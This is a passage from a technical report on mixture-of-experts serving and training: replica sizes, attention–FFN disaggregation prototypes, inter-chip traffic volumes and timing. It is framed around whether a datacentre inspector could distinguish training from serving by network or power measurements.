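The replicas in the 2026 rows are all smaller than DeepSeek's own decode groups, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Most of the 2026 rows describe tests by researchers, who may have had only one server or rack, while the two largest replicas belong to DeepSeek, which has enough users to fill them. Those two, the first with 320 chips and its successor with 144, are the only ones larger than the 128-chip pod proposed in 2024. Liu and colleagues at Baidu write more generally that models such as DeepSeek-V3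 and Kimi K2 need "dozens of GPUs" per serving instance.

### Why large replicas pay

Since reading weights from memory limits the speed of decode, each token costs less when more of them share one reading of an expert's weights. If N chips share the experts and each chip handles B tokens per step, an expert receives on average

tokens per expert = N × B × k / E,

where k is the number of experts a token uses and E the number of routed experts in the layer. For DeepSeek-V3, k/E is 8/256. With the 88 tokens per chip estimated earlier for DeepSeek's service, an expert gets 44 tokens per step in a replica of 16 chips and 396 in a replica of 144, before any division among extra copies.

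Each chip in the larger replica computes as much as before but reads the weights of fewer experts. On a GB200, whose memory delivers 7.9 TB/s according to Fu and colleagues, reading the weights of 16 experts in every layer takes about 5.2 milliseconds, compared with 0.65 milliseconds for two experts.

Holding fewer weights also leaves each chip room for more users' KV caches. The following calculation for DeepSeek-V3 on 80 GB chips assumes one byte per parameter, the published numbers of extra expert copies, and a full copy on every chip of the 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts. It ignores working memory.

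| Chips sharing the experts | Experts per chip in each layer | Weights per chip | Left for KV cache | Tokens in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 58 GB | 22 GB | 310,000 |
| 32 | 9 | 40 GB | 40 GB | 570,000 |
| 72 | 4 | 27 GB | 53 GB | 750,000 |
| 144 | 2 | 22 GB | 58 GB | 820,000 |
| 320 | 1 | 20 GB | 60 GB | 860,000 |

Going from 16 to 32 chips raises each chip's capacity by more than 80%, but going from 144 to 320 adds only about 5%. Memory is therefore a good reason to spread a replica over several servers, but hardly a reason to spread it over hundreds of chips.

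In LMSYS's test, a server in the 72-chip decode group produced 5.2 times as many tokens as one in a 16-chip replica that used tensor parallelism. LMSYS attributes the gain largely to batches four times as large. It estimates the cost of a million output tokens at $0.20, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. The two setups also differed in the form of parallelism and other parts of the software, so the number of chips cannot account for the whole gain.

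Fu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same serving program and changing only the number of GPUs that shared the experts. In every case the best group size was 16 or 32 GPUs, and 64 was worse. The best size produced 22 to 114% more tokens per GPU than a group of four. The models had 229 to 397 billion parameters, so their weights left more room on each chip than DeepSeek-V3's would. The best group size may well be higher for a larger model.

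With speculative decoding, the best number fell to between 8 and 16. In this method, a cheaper program guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them all in one step. With three guesses, each request sends four tokens through the experts per step instead of one, so fewer chips are enough to keep the experts busy. (Fu and colleagues simulated the guesses and fixed how many the model accepted.)

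Changes in model design may instead increase the number of accelerators per replica. Liu and colleagues point out that newer models have more and smaller experts and use a smaller share of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of 384, or one in 64, compared with one in 32 for V3. To give each expert the same number of tokens, a V4-Pro replica has to process twice as many tokens per step as a V3 replica, either by processing more on each chip or by using more chips.

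### What limits the size of a replica

The cost of keeping a replica's chips in step rises with their number, as vLLM notes, and the speed of the network matters too. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when computation can hide the exchange of tokens between chips:

operations per second / bytes per second ≤ 6,144.

By this rule, a 50 GB/s InfiniBand link can keep up with a chip that performs 307 trillion operations per second, and a 900 GB/s NVLink connection can keep up with one that performs about 5,500 trillion. If an operator spreads a replica beyond a rack's fast links, a chip that computes faster than its InfiniBand link can deliver tokens has to wait. The rule covers only bandwidth, but in decode the fixed delay of each small transfer can matter as much.

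Uneven demand for experts also slows a replica more as it grows, because each chip holds fewer experts. Suppose one expert receives three times as many tokens as each of the others. The chip holding it has 12.5% more load than the other chips if each chip holds 16 experts (18/16), twice their load if each holds two, and three times their load if each holds one. The other chips have to wait for it before starting the next layer.

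LMSYS simulated this effect and found that the chips spent less of their time computing as the number of servers increased. Extra copies of busy experts helped considerably but did not remove the problem, and LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) also reports that the load can still be uneven despite such copies. *ISER-MoE* tested a faster way of copying busy experts while the model is running. On 40 to 56 GPUs, it increased output per GPU by 1.4 to 1.9% and cut 90th-percentile response time by 3 to 4%. These small gains suggest that either little imbalance remained in replicas of this size or the method corrected only part of it.

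Replicas with more chips fail more often, because one failed chip can stop the whole replica. Li and colleagues cite one failure every 7.9 hours in clusters of 1,024 GPUs. If failures are equally likely on every chip, a replica of 16 chips would fail about every three weeks, one of 144 every 56 hours, and one of 320 every 25 hours.

The time lost to failures depends on how long recovery takes. Restarting the DeepSeek-V3 instance on 80 chips took 83 seconds, and a recovery method that continues without the failed chip reduced this to 10 seconds in the best case. Even with a full restart, a replica of 320 chips would lose less than 0.1% of its time. Failures are therefore a minor reason to keep replicas small if throughput is the only concern, although each failure interrupts every user of the replica at once. If the software must also recompile its program from scratch, which can take up to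 15 minutes, the loss rises to about 1%.

An operator also needs enough users to fill a large replica. *ISER-MoE* used 16 decode GPUs for loads of 2,626 and 1,152 simultaneous requests, but 32 for loads of 736 and 388. A likely reason is that each user gets an answer sooner when each GPU has fewer requests to handle and fewer experts to read. The most economical size therefore depends on how fast the operator wants the service to be, so two companies with the same model and hardware may reasonably choose different sizes.

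### NVL72 and CloudMatrix384 as serving units

An NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs in 18 servers, but a decode group of 32 GPUs can run within the rack without sending expert traffic over the scale-out network. For DeepSeek-V3 and R1, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 input tokens per second per GPU (3.8 times the H100 result) and 13,386 output tokens (4.8 times). Part of the increase comes from storing the experts in NVFP4. With the older number formats, the rates were 18,471 and 9,087.

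A rack is usually not the same thing as a replica. The largest configuration in *ISER-MoE* had five prefill replicas of eight GPUs and one decode replica of 16, all in one rack. Both the expert traffic and the KV caches could stay inside it, so a monitor between racks might record little more than text from this service. (The test replayed coding sessions in which about 95% of the KV cache came from earlier requests. If an operator kept such caches outside the rack, loading them would add traffic.)

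Huawei Cloud uses its own platform, xDeepServe, to serve models on CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Huawei processors called NPUs. Li and colleagues write that its production deployments of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen span hundreds of NPUs. This figure covers whole deployments. The single DeepSeek-V3 instance in their test used 80 NPUs, so four instances of that size would fit into one CloudMatrix384. xDeepServe can also split a replica into two groups of NPUs, one for the attention layers and one for the expert layers, and the operator can set the size of each group independently.

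### Replica sizes in training

A training run synchronizes far more chips than any serving replica in the table, but it usually divides them into replicas too. For Llama 3.1 405B, the batch sizes given earlier imply about 125 replicas of 128 H100s each, or 16,000 GPUs in total. DeepSeek trained V3 on far fewer chips, divided into larger replicas.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the training run | About 16,000 | 2,048 |
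| Chips per training replica | 128 | 1,024 |
| Chips per serving replica | 16 | 32 for prefill, 144 or 320 for decode |

The size of a DeepSeek-V3 replica depends on what counts as a copy. The training run has only two copies of the experts, so a complete replica has 1,024 chips. It has 128 copies of the attention layers, each occupying 16 chips, one per pipeline stage, so counting data-parallel copies by their attention layers gives groups of 16. The same ambiguity exists in serving, where DeepSeek's decode replica of 144 chips contains 144 copies of the attention layers.

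An inspector who found 128 or 144 chips exchanging data in every layer could not tell from the group's size whether it was one replica in a Llama training run or a DeepSeek decode replica. Several thousand chips working in step would be a stronger reason to suspect training, because the largest published serving replica has 320.

That comparison is based on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how many chips serve one copy of their own models, so outsiders can only estimate the number. To estimate the minimum needed to hold a model in memory, they would have to guess its parameter count and number format. A model with five trillion parameters, for example, would need at least 20 H200s in NVFP4 and at least 36 at one byte per parameter. The economical number of chips would be even harder to guess. For DeepSeek-V3, it was first 36 times the memory minimum and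 later 16 times, on the same type of chip.

The size of a pod doesn't determine how many chips one replica uses either. The 4,096-chip Google pod that Zhu and colleagues list could hold one very large replica or hundreds of small ones.

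## Prototypes that put attention and expert layers on separate chips

In the deployments covered so far, every chip that generates text holds the attention weights, its own users' KV caches and a few experts. Attention–FFN disaggregation (AFD) puts the attention layers on one group of chips and the experts on another, so each token crosses the network twice in every MoE layer. Engineers have built several such systems since 2025. They disagree about whether the split serves more users than ordinary expert parallelism on the same hardware, and most of their evidence comes from tests.

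### One decode step on two groups of chips

Like a large expert-parallel replica, AFD is meant to give each expert more tokens each time its weights are read. Attention doesn't benefit from larger batches in the same way, because it reads a separate KV cache for each user. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, gives the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. An A100 has to apply each weight it reads to about 156 tokens to reach its full computing speed. In a batch of 156 tokens, each expert gets only 39 on average, so the chip runs at 25% of its capacity. Combining four such batches from different attention chips would give each expert an average of 156 tokens.

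In a decode step, every MoE layer still goes through routing, dispatch, computation and combine. Under AFD, the attention chips do the routing, send the tokens' vectors to the expert chips, and add up the results before starting the next layer. The expert chips only compute, and they store nothing about users. Li and colleagues at Huawei report that the expert chips in the company's version run in an endless loop and compute whenever a batch arrives.

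With a single batch, each group would be idle while the other worked. The software therefore divides the batch into micro-batches, so that the experts can process one while the attention chips work on another. The number of micro-batches m has to satisfy

m ≥ 2 × (1 + T_c / T_f),

where T_f is the time either group needs to compute one micro-batch in one layer, and T_c is the time to send it in one direction. A micro-batch takes 2T_f + 2T_c to get through a layer, and the others have to fill that time. Three are enough if sending takes less than half as long as computing; otherwise the system needs four. In ByteDance's tests, a second micro-batch raised throughput 1.9-fold and a third added another 10 to 38%. The rule assumes that both groups take about the same time, so the operator also has to choose their sizes to match.

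### Traffic between the two groups

The earlier formula for expert traffic still gives about 10 MB per token for DeepSeek-V3 if every expert gets its own copy of the vector. Ordinary expert parallelism keeps a little of this traffic on the token's own chip or server, but AFD places no experts there, so all of it crosses the network.

Sending one copy to each expert server reduces the amount. The Chinese company StepFun (2025), in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, describes a model with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, which the attention chips send at one byte per number and the expert chips return at two. With two expert servers, and if all 61 layers exchange data, a token causes

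61 × 2 × 7,168 × (1 + 2) = 2.6 MB

of traffic. That is less than the 3.7 MB between servers in DeepSeek-V3's prefill, because there are fewer expert servers to reach.

In StepFun's main test, two attention servers and two expert servers, each with eight GPUs, produced 4,039 tokens per second per GPU. By this calculation, each attention GPU sent about 7 GB/s and received about 14 GB/s, while each expert GPU sent about 14 GB/s and received about 7 GB/s. Training DeepSeek-V3 generated about 13 GB/s of traffic between servers in each direction, so the average rate again does not distinguish serving from training.

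The transfers are small and very frequent. StepFun allows 50 milliseconds per token and divides this equally between attention, communication and experts, so each gets 272 microseconds per layer. An attention GPU therefore sends a micro-batch about 3,700 times per second, sending 1.8 MB and receiving 3.7 MB back each time. The data for any one micro-batch moves in one direction at a time, but once the pipeline is full, the links carry data in both directions at once.

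AFD changes the pattern of traffic between chips more than the volume. Liu and colleagues describe its communication as a bipartite graph, in which attention chips send to expert chips and vice versa. There is little traffic within either group, except between chips in the same server that split a layer. In an ordinary all-to-all, by contrast, every chip can send to every other.

The groups also tend to differ in size. Fu and colleagues tested up to 17 attention servers for one expert server. At that ratio, each expert chip handles 17 times as much of this traffic as an attention chip, a difference that an inspector with a counter on every port could notice. The two-to-one ratio between data received and data sent is less informative because it comes from StepFun's number formats. MegaScale-Infer used 16-bit numbers throughout, so the same amount of data went each way.

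### MegaScale-Infer, Step-3 and xDeepServe

ByteDance's engineers tested MegaScale-Infer on 64 Ampere GPUs in eight servers, using recorded production requests. With two models of 132 and 141 billion parameters, it produced 1.28 times as many tokens per GPU as NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and 2.56 times as many as vLLM. With a model of 317 billion parameters, the factors were 1.90 and 7.11. TensorRT-LLM and vLLM ran each of the smaller models on one server, where decode sends nothing over the scale-out network, while MegaScale-Infer spread every model over several servers. AFD can therefore create heavy traffic between servers for a model that could run on one.

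The system also lets the operator buy different chips for the two groups. With H20s for attention and cheaper L40S chips for the experts, it produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as TensorRT-LLM on H20s for the same hardware cost. ByteDance allowed 150 milliseconds per token in these tests, which StepFun considers too slow for a chatbot.

StepFun compared Step-3's 4,039 tokens per second per GPU with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3, a figure DeepSeek had published for 128 H800s at the same text length and minimum speed per user. AFD can't account for the whole gap, since Step-3 is a smaller model with a less demanding form of attention and ran on newer GPUs. StepFun estimated that a version enlarged to roughly DeepSeek-V3's size, with attention at DeepSeek's precision, would reach 2,880. That would reduce the lead from 74% to 24%, and the newer GPUs may account for part of the remaining lead.

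Longer texts need more attention servers but not more expert servers. StepFun extrapolates that texts averaging 32,000 tokens would need 16 attention servers and two expert servers, or 144 GPUs, compared with 32 GPUs for 4,000 tokens. StepFun connects both groups to the same switches so that the delay is equal between every pair of machines. The traffic between the groups leaves the servers but doesn't reach the links above those switches, so a monitor on those links would miss it.

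The xDeepServe paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports a peak decode throughput of 2,400 tokens per second per chip, at about 50 milliseconds per token. The figure shows that the platform is fast, but measuring AFD's contribution would require running the same test with and without it.

### Comparisons with well-tuned expert parallelism

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on how well the engineers set up the alternative. Fu and colleagues built a system called FastAFD for one GB200 NVL72 rack and compared it with vLLM on three models. When vLLM spread the experts over only four GPUs, FastAFD produced 1.30 to 2.36 times as many tokens per GPU. That range fell to 0.99 to 1.17 when vLLM could use the best number of GPUs for each test.

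They explain the result as a product of three terms:

speedup = (b_A / b_V) × (T_V / T_A) × r / (r + 1).

Here b is the number of requests per GPU and T is the time for one decode step. A marks the attention GPUs under AFD, and V marks ordinary vLLM. The last term accounts for the expert servers, which handle no requests of their own; r is the number of attention servers per expert server. For Qwen3 with 16,000-token texts, the product of the first two terms is 1.28 and r is 11, so the speedup is 1.28 × 11/12 = 1.17. For MiniMax-M2.5 with 4,000-token texts, the product is 1.12 and r is 9, so there is almost no gain.

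MiniMax-M2.5 benefits little because its experts do so little work that moving them hardly shortens a step. The third model, Qwen3.5, has many attention layers whose computing time doesn't grow with text length. One expert server can therefore keep up with only five attention servers, so a sixth of the GPUs serve no users. Speculative decoding increases the experts' work per step, and MiniMax-M2.5 gained up to 8% with it.

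*AFD-Ledger* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Meituan, calculated the best layout with and without AFD for 36 combinations of model, chip and speed requirement. With only one type of chip available, AFD was better in seven. In one case with 72 H200s, AFD raised the share of the expert chips' computing power in use from 27.9% to 84.3%, but the whole system produced 29% fewer tokens than the best layout without AFD. The expert chips could no longer hold KV caches, and that loss outweighed the gain from using them more fully. In three physical tests of Meituan's LongCat 2.0, the calculation correctly predicted which layout would be better, with errors of 6.6 to 9.6%.

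| AFD system | Compared with | Relative throughput per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MegaScale-Infer, 64 Ampere GPUs | TensorRT-LLM on one or two servers | 1.28 to 1.90 |
| Step-3, 32 Hopper GPUs | DeepSeek-V3 on 128 H800s | 1.74 (different models) |
| FastAFD, up to 72 GB200s | Experts spread over 4 GPUs | 1.30 to 2.36 |
| FastAFD, up to 72 GB200s | Experts spread over the best number of GPUs | 0.99 to 1.17 |
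| AFD-Ledger, 72 H200s (calculated) | Best ordinary layout | 0.71 |

The two 2026 studies don't fully agree. For Qwen3 with texts of 8,000 tokens, Fu and colleagues measured a 10% gain from separating the layers, whereas Qiu and colleagues calculated a 1% loss. The calculation probably overstates how well the ordinary layout performs, because it has that layout doing best with the experts spread over all 72 GPUs, while in the measurements 64 GPUs did worse than 16. However, the gap between the two results is not much larger than the calculation's known error.

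Mixing chip types has more potential but is harder to get right. Qiu and colleagues recalculated ByteDance's comparison of H20s plus L40S chips with H20s alone, letting both sides choose from the same list of chips. The best ordinary layout used only L40S chips and was about 5% ahead. In other cases, the right pair of chips made AFD up to 1.8 times as productive, but the same pair could produce less than half as much under a different budget or speed requirement.

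On ordinary clusters, the network can cancel the gain, which Liu and colleagues call a "dead zone". Adding expert servers leaves fewer experts on each chip, but the scale-out network still limits how many tokens can arrive in the time available for a layer. The expert chips finish sooner and then sit idle, so they do no more useful work than before. AFD also handles uneven load less well, partly because operators can only add or remove whole servers. Liu and colleagues expect AFD to help mainly on systems with a very large scale-up network, and for models with few, large experts.

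StepFun's own formula also suggests that AFD over InfiniBand or Ethernet becomes harder to justify as models become sparser. For a model with Step-3's number of layers and vector length, H800 servers can keep their experts busy only if each token uses at least 5.8% of the experts. StepFun designed Step-3 to use about 8%. Of two DeepSeek models with the same dimensions, DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses less than 2%.

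Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AFORE*, measured the effect of uneven load on 16 A100s, with four for prefill, four for attention and eight for the experts. When some experts were much more popular than others, throughput fell by 20.1% under AFD and by 11.9% without it, because one overloaded expert chip delays the whole pipeline. Under AFD, the attention chips determine which experts a micro-batch needs before it reaches the expert chips. AFORE uses this information to move expert weights between GPUs while earlier micro-batches are still in progress, which increased throughput by 10.1 to 17.6% over the best competing method. All of the methods compared used AFD, so these gains don't show that AFD beats the ordinary layout. The test shows that model weights can move between chips during normal serving, although here they moved over NVLink, where an inspector is unlikely to see them.

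### How close AFD is to production

*Should You Split Decode?* (2026) lists seven systems that separate attention from the feed-forward layers, including the three early ones above. But its examples of software that operators can use in production (Dynamo, SGLang, llm-d and Corsair) separate only prefill from decode.

Huawei comes closest to confirmed use. Its production platform supports AFD, but that doesn't prove that customers' requests run on it, and Li and colleagues at Huawei describe the layout with attention and experts on the same chips as the one that resembles typical deployments. StepFun writes that Step-3 "may be one of the first production quality serving systems" to use the split, but this describes the software's quality and doesn't show that it is in production use. MegaScale-Infer's published results come from test clusters. Fu and colleagues report that vLLM has an experimental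 plug-in for AFD and that NVIDIA is building the split into its Vera Rubin platform, where experts would run on separate accelerators called Groq LPX. A large chipmaker's commitment is a better sign of future use than another prototype, but it is still a plan for new hardware.

### The same split in training

Zeng and colleagues applied AFD to training in DisagMoE, which they tested on 128 H800s in 16 servers. One group of GPUs runs the attention layers and another runs the experts. The groups exchange activations in the forward pass, as they would in serving, and gradients travel the same route in reverse in the backward pass. Because training stores much more data per parameter than serving does, DisagMoE also divides the layers among several pairs of groups, which work as a pipeline.

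DisagMoE trained models up to 1.81 times as fast as a standard method in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software. Its average gain over DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for overlapping communication with computation, was 5 to 13%.

The design's origin matters more to an inspector than its speedup. DisagMoE takes its method of exchanging data between unequal groups from MegaScale-Infer and Step-3, and at least four of its authors also worked on MegaScale-Infer. Engineers moved a communication pattern from serving to training within about a year, which is some evidence, though from only one research system, that training and serving designs are converging. An inspector who found two groups of chips exchanging small batches thousands of times per second could no longer be confident that the cluster was serving users.

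Traffic among the attention chips may still reveal training. In DisagMoE, these chips work as data-parallel copies, so they have to combine their gradients, which attention chips in serving never do. An inspector who had identified the two groups could therefore look for regular traffic within the attention group, although it would be small compared with the traffic between the groups.

### More machines or larger racks

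Engineers keep dividing serving into more parts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes separate groups of processors for prefill, decode and caching. According to *Should You Split Decode?*, a system called SQD also separates two types of attention layer. Each division sends some data over the network that used to stay on one chip, so serving will probably require more communication between chips in the coming years.

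This traffic is less likely to spread over ordinary networks. In one FastAFD test, 28 attention GPUs and four expert GPUs served Qwen3 at 2,518 tokens per second per GPU. If the system used one byte per number on the way to the expert GPUs and two on the way back, each expert GPU had to return about 56 GB/s with one copy per GPU, or 124 GB/s with one copy per expert. Both rates exceed the capacity of a 50 GB/s InfiniBand link. Fu and colleagues also needed only two micro-batches because NVLink is so fast, and a third would have made the attention chips less efficient. The evidence therefore suggests that new hardware will run replicas with more chips inside larger scale-up networks.

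If a whole replica fits in one rack, a monitor between racks would record mostly text and some KV caches. A training run across many racks would still have to send its gradients past that monitor, so serving and training would be easier to tell apart than on today's H100 clusters. If AFD spread over several racks, the monitor would record traffic similar to Step-3's 7 to 14 GB/s per GPU, which is close to training rates.

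A large scale-up network can span several racks, though. CloudMatrix384 connects 48 servers, too many for one rack, so some of its fast internal links must run between racks. A monitor on those links would record the full exchange between attention and experts, while one on the ordinary network would record almost none of it. The same could happen with NVIDIA's design if the Groq accelerators sit in their own rack, next to the GPUs that hold the KV caches.

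Existing clusters will also stay in use for years. For H100s and H800s connected by InfiniBand, Liu and colleagues' analysis favors ordinary expert parallelism over AFD. Without AFD, there are no separate groups of attention and expert chips exchanging traffic over the network, but DeepSeek's decode replicas still send about 18 GB/s per chip between servers.

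## Measurements of rhythm and load in training and serving traffic

A chip in one of DeepSeek's decode replicas sends about as much data between servers as a chip in training, so an inspector may learn more from the timing of this traffic than from its volume. Both workloads alternate between computing and communicating, and the iteration cadence is the rate at which they repeat this cycle. Some of the evidence on cadence comes from network recordings, but much comes from power meters or from counts of requests and servers, which are poor substitutes. Power can fall when network traffic peaks, because chips draw less electricity while they wait for gradients.

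### Cycles from under a millisecond to a day

The shortest cycle is the exchange of tokens in an MoE layer. Analytics Vidhya gives a speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second for DeepSeek, so a decode step takes 45 to 50 milliseconds if it produces one token per user. In that time the 58 MoE layers complete 116 exchanges, about one every 0.4 milliseconds. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026), a modeling study of decode for DeepSeek-V3, puts the base latency of an exchange at 5.9 microseconds within a server and 26.5 microseconds between servers. At the higher value, base latency takes up about 3 milliseconds of each step.

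How long a prefill batch takes depends on how many tokens the operator puts into it. In LMSYS's test with 2,000-token prompts, each chip processed about 6,500 tokens per second. At that rate, a batch with one prompt per chip would take 0.3 seconds, and a batch with four per chip would take 1.2 seconds.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates training runs with 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, a range taken from an earlier model of training loads. The two large runs discussed in earlier sections were slower. A step took 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B and about 20 seconds for DeepSeek-V3, as estimated from DeepSeek's published settings.

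Each training step also contains a faster cycle. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports the traffic that a GPU sent during one step of training a model with 145 billion parameters. The traffic switched on and off in regular blocks. If a step consists of m micro-batches, the GPU goes through 2m blocks, one for each forward pass and one for each backward pass. A Llama replica processed 16 sequences per step, so with one sequence per micro-batch it would go through 32 blocks of about 0.19 seconds each. Each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 copies of the attention layers processed 120 sequences per step, which makes 240 blocks of about 0.08 seconds. (Both figures are averages and ignore idle time in the pipeline.)

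The table lists these cycles from fastest to slowest. Identifying a cycle's frequency requires more than two readings per cycle, so the last column gives half the length of the shortest cycle in each row.

| Cycle | Duration | Frequency | Basis of the figure | Longest interval between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange within a layer, in decode | 0.4 ms | 2,400 Hz | Calculated from DeepSeek's output speed | 0.2 ms |
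| Decode step | 45–50 ms | 20–22 Hz | DeepSeek's average output speed | 22 ms |
| Forward or backward pass of a training micro-batch | 0.08–0.19 s | 5–12 Hz | Calculated from two published runs | 40 ms |
| Prefill batch | 0.3–1.2 s | 0.8–3.3 Hz | Calculated from LMSYS's throughput | 0.15 s |
| Training step | 0.7–20 s | 0.05–1.5 Hz | Simulation settings and two published runs | 0.3 s |
| Daily demand | 24 hours | 0.00001 Hz | Server counts and request records | 12 hours |

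The inspector could not identify the workload from its frequency alone. A prefill batch can take as long as a short training step, and decode steps come only about twice as fast as DeepSeek-V3's training passes. Slower decode would remove even that difference. At the 150 milliseconds per token that ByteDance allowed when it tested MegaScale-Infer, a decode replica completes 6.7 steps per second, which is within the range for training passes. Training can also reach the frequency of ordinary decode. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds, or 20 to 40 Hz, in a passage on synchronized workloads.

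### Why one training step looks like the next

A training job does the same work at every step. The operator chooses the layout at the start and keeps it. Each step usually processes the same number of sequences of the same length and ends by exchanging the same number of gradients. The next step starts as soon as the chips are ready, because training doesn't wait for user requests.

*Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) profiles one step of training a seven-billion-parameter model and contrasts training traffic with ordinary cloud traffic. Cloud traffic is predictable in total but random in detail, whereas in training the order of computations and transfers determines even the details. *HyGra* (2026) describes bandwidth between servers during training as alternating between a short fluctuating phase and a steady phase.

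*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzes a trace from training an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s. It finds 65,870 moments when several transfers competed for the same links, but only 1,488 different combinations of transfers and links, so each combination occurred about 44 times on average. The same transfers therefore kept meeting on the same links, although these counts don't show how exact the timing was.

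The timing of training steps drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheating, busy processors and congested links can reduce throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Checkpoints and evaluations also interrupt the sequence of steps. In an MoE model, the router's choices change the amount of data exchanged but not the order of the exchanges.

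### Recordings from training clusters

The best evidence of regular network traffic in production comes from Huawei's cloud business. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a tool that has monitored training jobs on one of its platforms since October 2024. Customers who rent machines there keep their software settings private, so the engineers have to infer what a job is doing from its network traffic. Switches copy the relevant parts of packets to a separate server, which records each transfer's start time, duration, size, sender and recipient.

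The tool works in four steps:

1. It groups all GPUs that exchange data, directly or through others, and merges groups that occupy the same servers. Each resulting group is one job.
2. For every pair of GPUs, it looks for sudden changes in the time between transfers. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps, so these changes mark the boundaries.
3. It checks the sizes of the transfers within each step. If they are all the same, the two GPUs are neighbors in a pipeline. If they vary, the GPUs are exchanging gradients.
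4. It takes the end of each burst of gradient traffic as the end of a training step and reconstructs the timeline of every GPU.

On real jobs, one minute of records was enough to identify every job and its form of parallelism. The reconstructed timelines were off by less than 0.3%, so training traffic was regular enough for an outsider to time the steps without access to the servers.

The tool might not work as well for an inspector. The platform offers training services, so the published accuracy does not measure how often the tool would mistake serving for training. The tool's first step would also group the chips of a decode replica into one "job". Jiang and colleagues concentrate on pipeline and data parallelism, whose traffic between servers has clear pauses. In DeepSeek-V3's training, expert traffic is much larger and continues throughout the step, which could make the pauses and gradient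 bursts harder to find.

Ordinary switch counters are much less informative. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organization used to develop language models. Around the peak of one job, the combined traffic on the server-facing ports of one part of the cluster ranged from 254.5 to 626.9 GB/s within a few seconds. A second job was running in the same part, and the counters could not separate the two jobs' traffic. Telemetry with a 60-second resolution also smooths out bursts shorter than a second, according to the paper. In 60 seconds, the Llama run would have completed about ten steps and DeepSeek-V3's run three.

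### The beat of a decode replica

Serving traffic, like training traffic, has a rhythm because chips have to wait for one another. In *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) argue that the operator determines the structure of this traffic when setting up the service. Their example is a model with five trillion parameters and 128 layers on 512 accelerators. Each layer requires four group exchanges, and one more follows at the end, so a decode step always consists of 513 exchanges among the same groups. The number of users changes only the amount of data. When the batch grows from one request to 16, the largest exchange grows from 256 to 768 KiB.

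The paper proposes a network whose optical connections stay the same for as long as the service runs, which is practical only if the traffic's structure is that stable. Its figures come from a model of the workload rather than recordings of a live service.

The start of each decode step should be visible in DeepSeek-V3's traffic, because the model's first three layers have no experts. If every layer takes equally long, the exchanges stop for about 2.3 milliseconds at the start of each step and then resume at intervals of about 0.4 milliseconds. The pause would recur 20 to 22 times per second, unless a second batch alternating with the first on the same chips filled it.

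Several things make the beat of decode less exact than that of training:

- Continuous batching. Serving software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work changes all the time. Padding hides part of this change. Thürmer and colleagues point out that production software rounds batches up to preset sizes, so a batch can gain or lose a few requests without sending more or less data.
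- Varying context lengths. In the five-trillion-parameter example, longer texts do not change the size of any exchange, but they lengthen the attention computation between exchanges. With the 88 users per chip estimated for DeepSeek's service, every additional 1,000 tokens of average context means that a chip has to read another 6.2 GB of KV cache per step. That would take about 0.8 milliseconds on a GB200, so the beat slows down gradually as conversations get longer.
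- Expert imbalance. The delay from the busiest expert chip changes with what users ask. Padding every transfer to the size of the largest would keep the number of bytes steady, but the waiting time would still vary.

These effects change the length of a step, but an inspector who could watch one replica's ports would still expect to see the same sequence of exchanges repeat at slightly varying intervals.

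When a meter covers many independent replicas, their fluctuations partly cancel out, because the replicas are not synchronized and some are computing while others are communicating. Kimpson and colleagues note that the total fluctuation of M independent replicas grows only in proportion to the square root of M. The total load of 100 serving replicas would therefore fluctuate about ten times as much as one replica's, while the load of 100 training replicas that all pause together would fluctuate 100 times as much as one replica's.

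Power measurements agree with this. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2 to 16 servers with four H100s each. The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power draw rose and fell together. The start-up phase, which all servers went through at once, contributed to this growth. The paper also cites measurements by Patel and colleagues in cloud data centers. At peak times, training clusters left only about 3% of their power allowance unused. Inference clusters left about 21% unused even though individual servers had high peaks, presumably because those peaks came at different times.

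### Changes in load within seconds

Vercellino and colleagues recorded power every 0.1 seconds, so their data are the most detailed here on short-term variation in serving. They served Llama 3 70B with vLLM on a single server, whose chips and processors can draw up to 3.52 kW and use about 0.42 kW when idle.

In one test, coding or chat requests arrived at a constant rate for three minutes. At 25 requests per second, power leveled off near 2.8 kW but dropped suddenly several times. In another test, the researchers submitted all the prompts at once, as in an offline job. Power rose quickly and, with more than about 325 prompts, reached the same 2.8 kW. It also dipped markedly in a few runs with many prompts. Online and offline serving thus differed little once the server had enough work, and the fluctuations that people associate with users appeared mainly at lower request rates.

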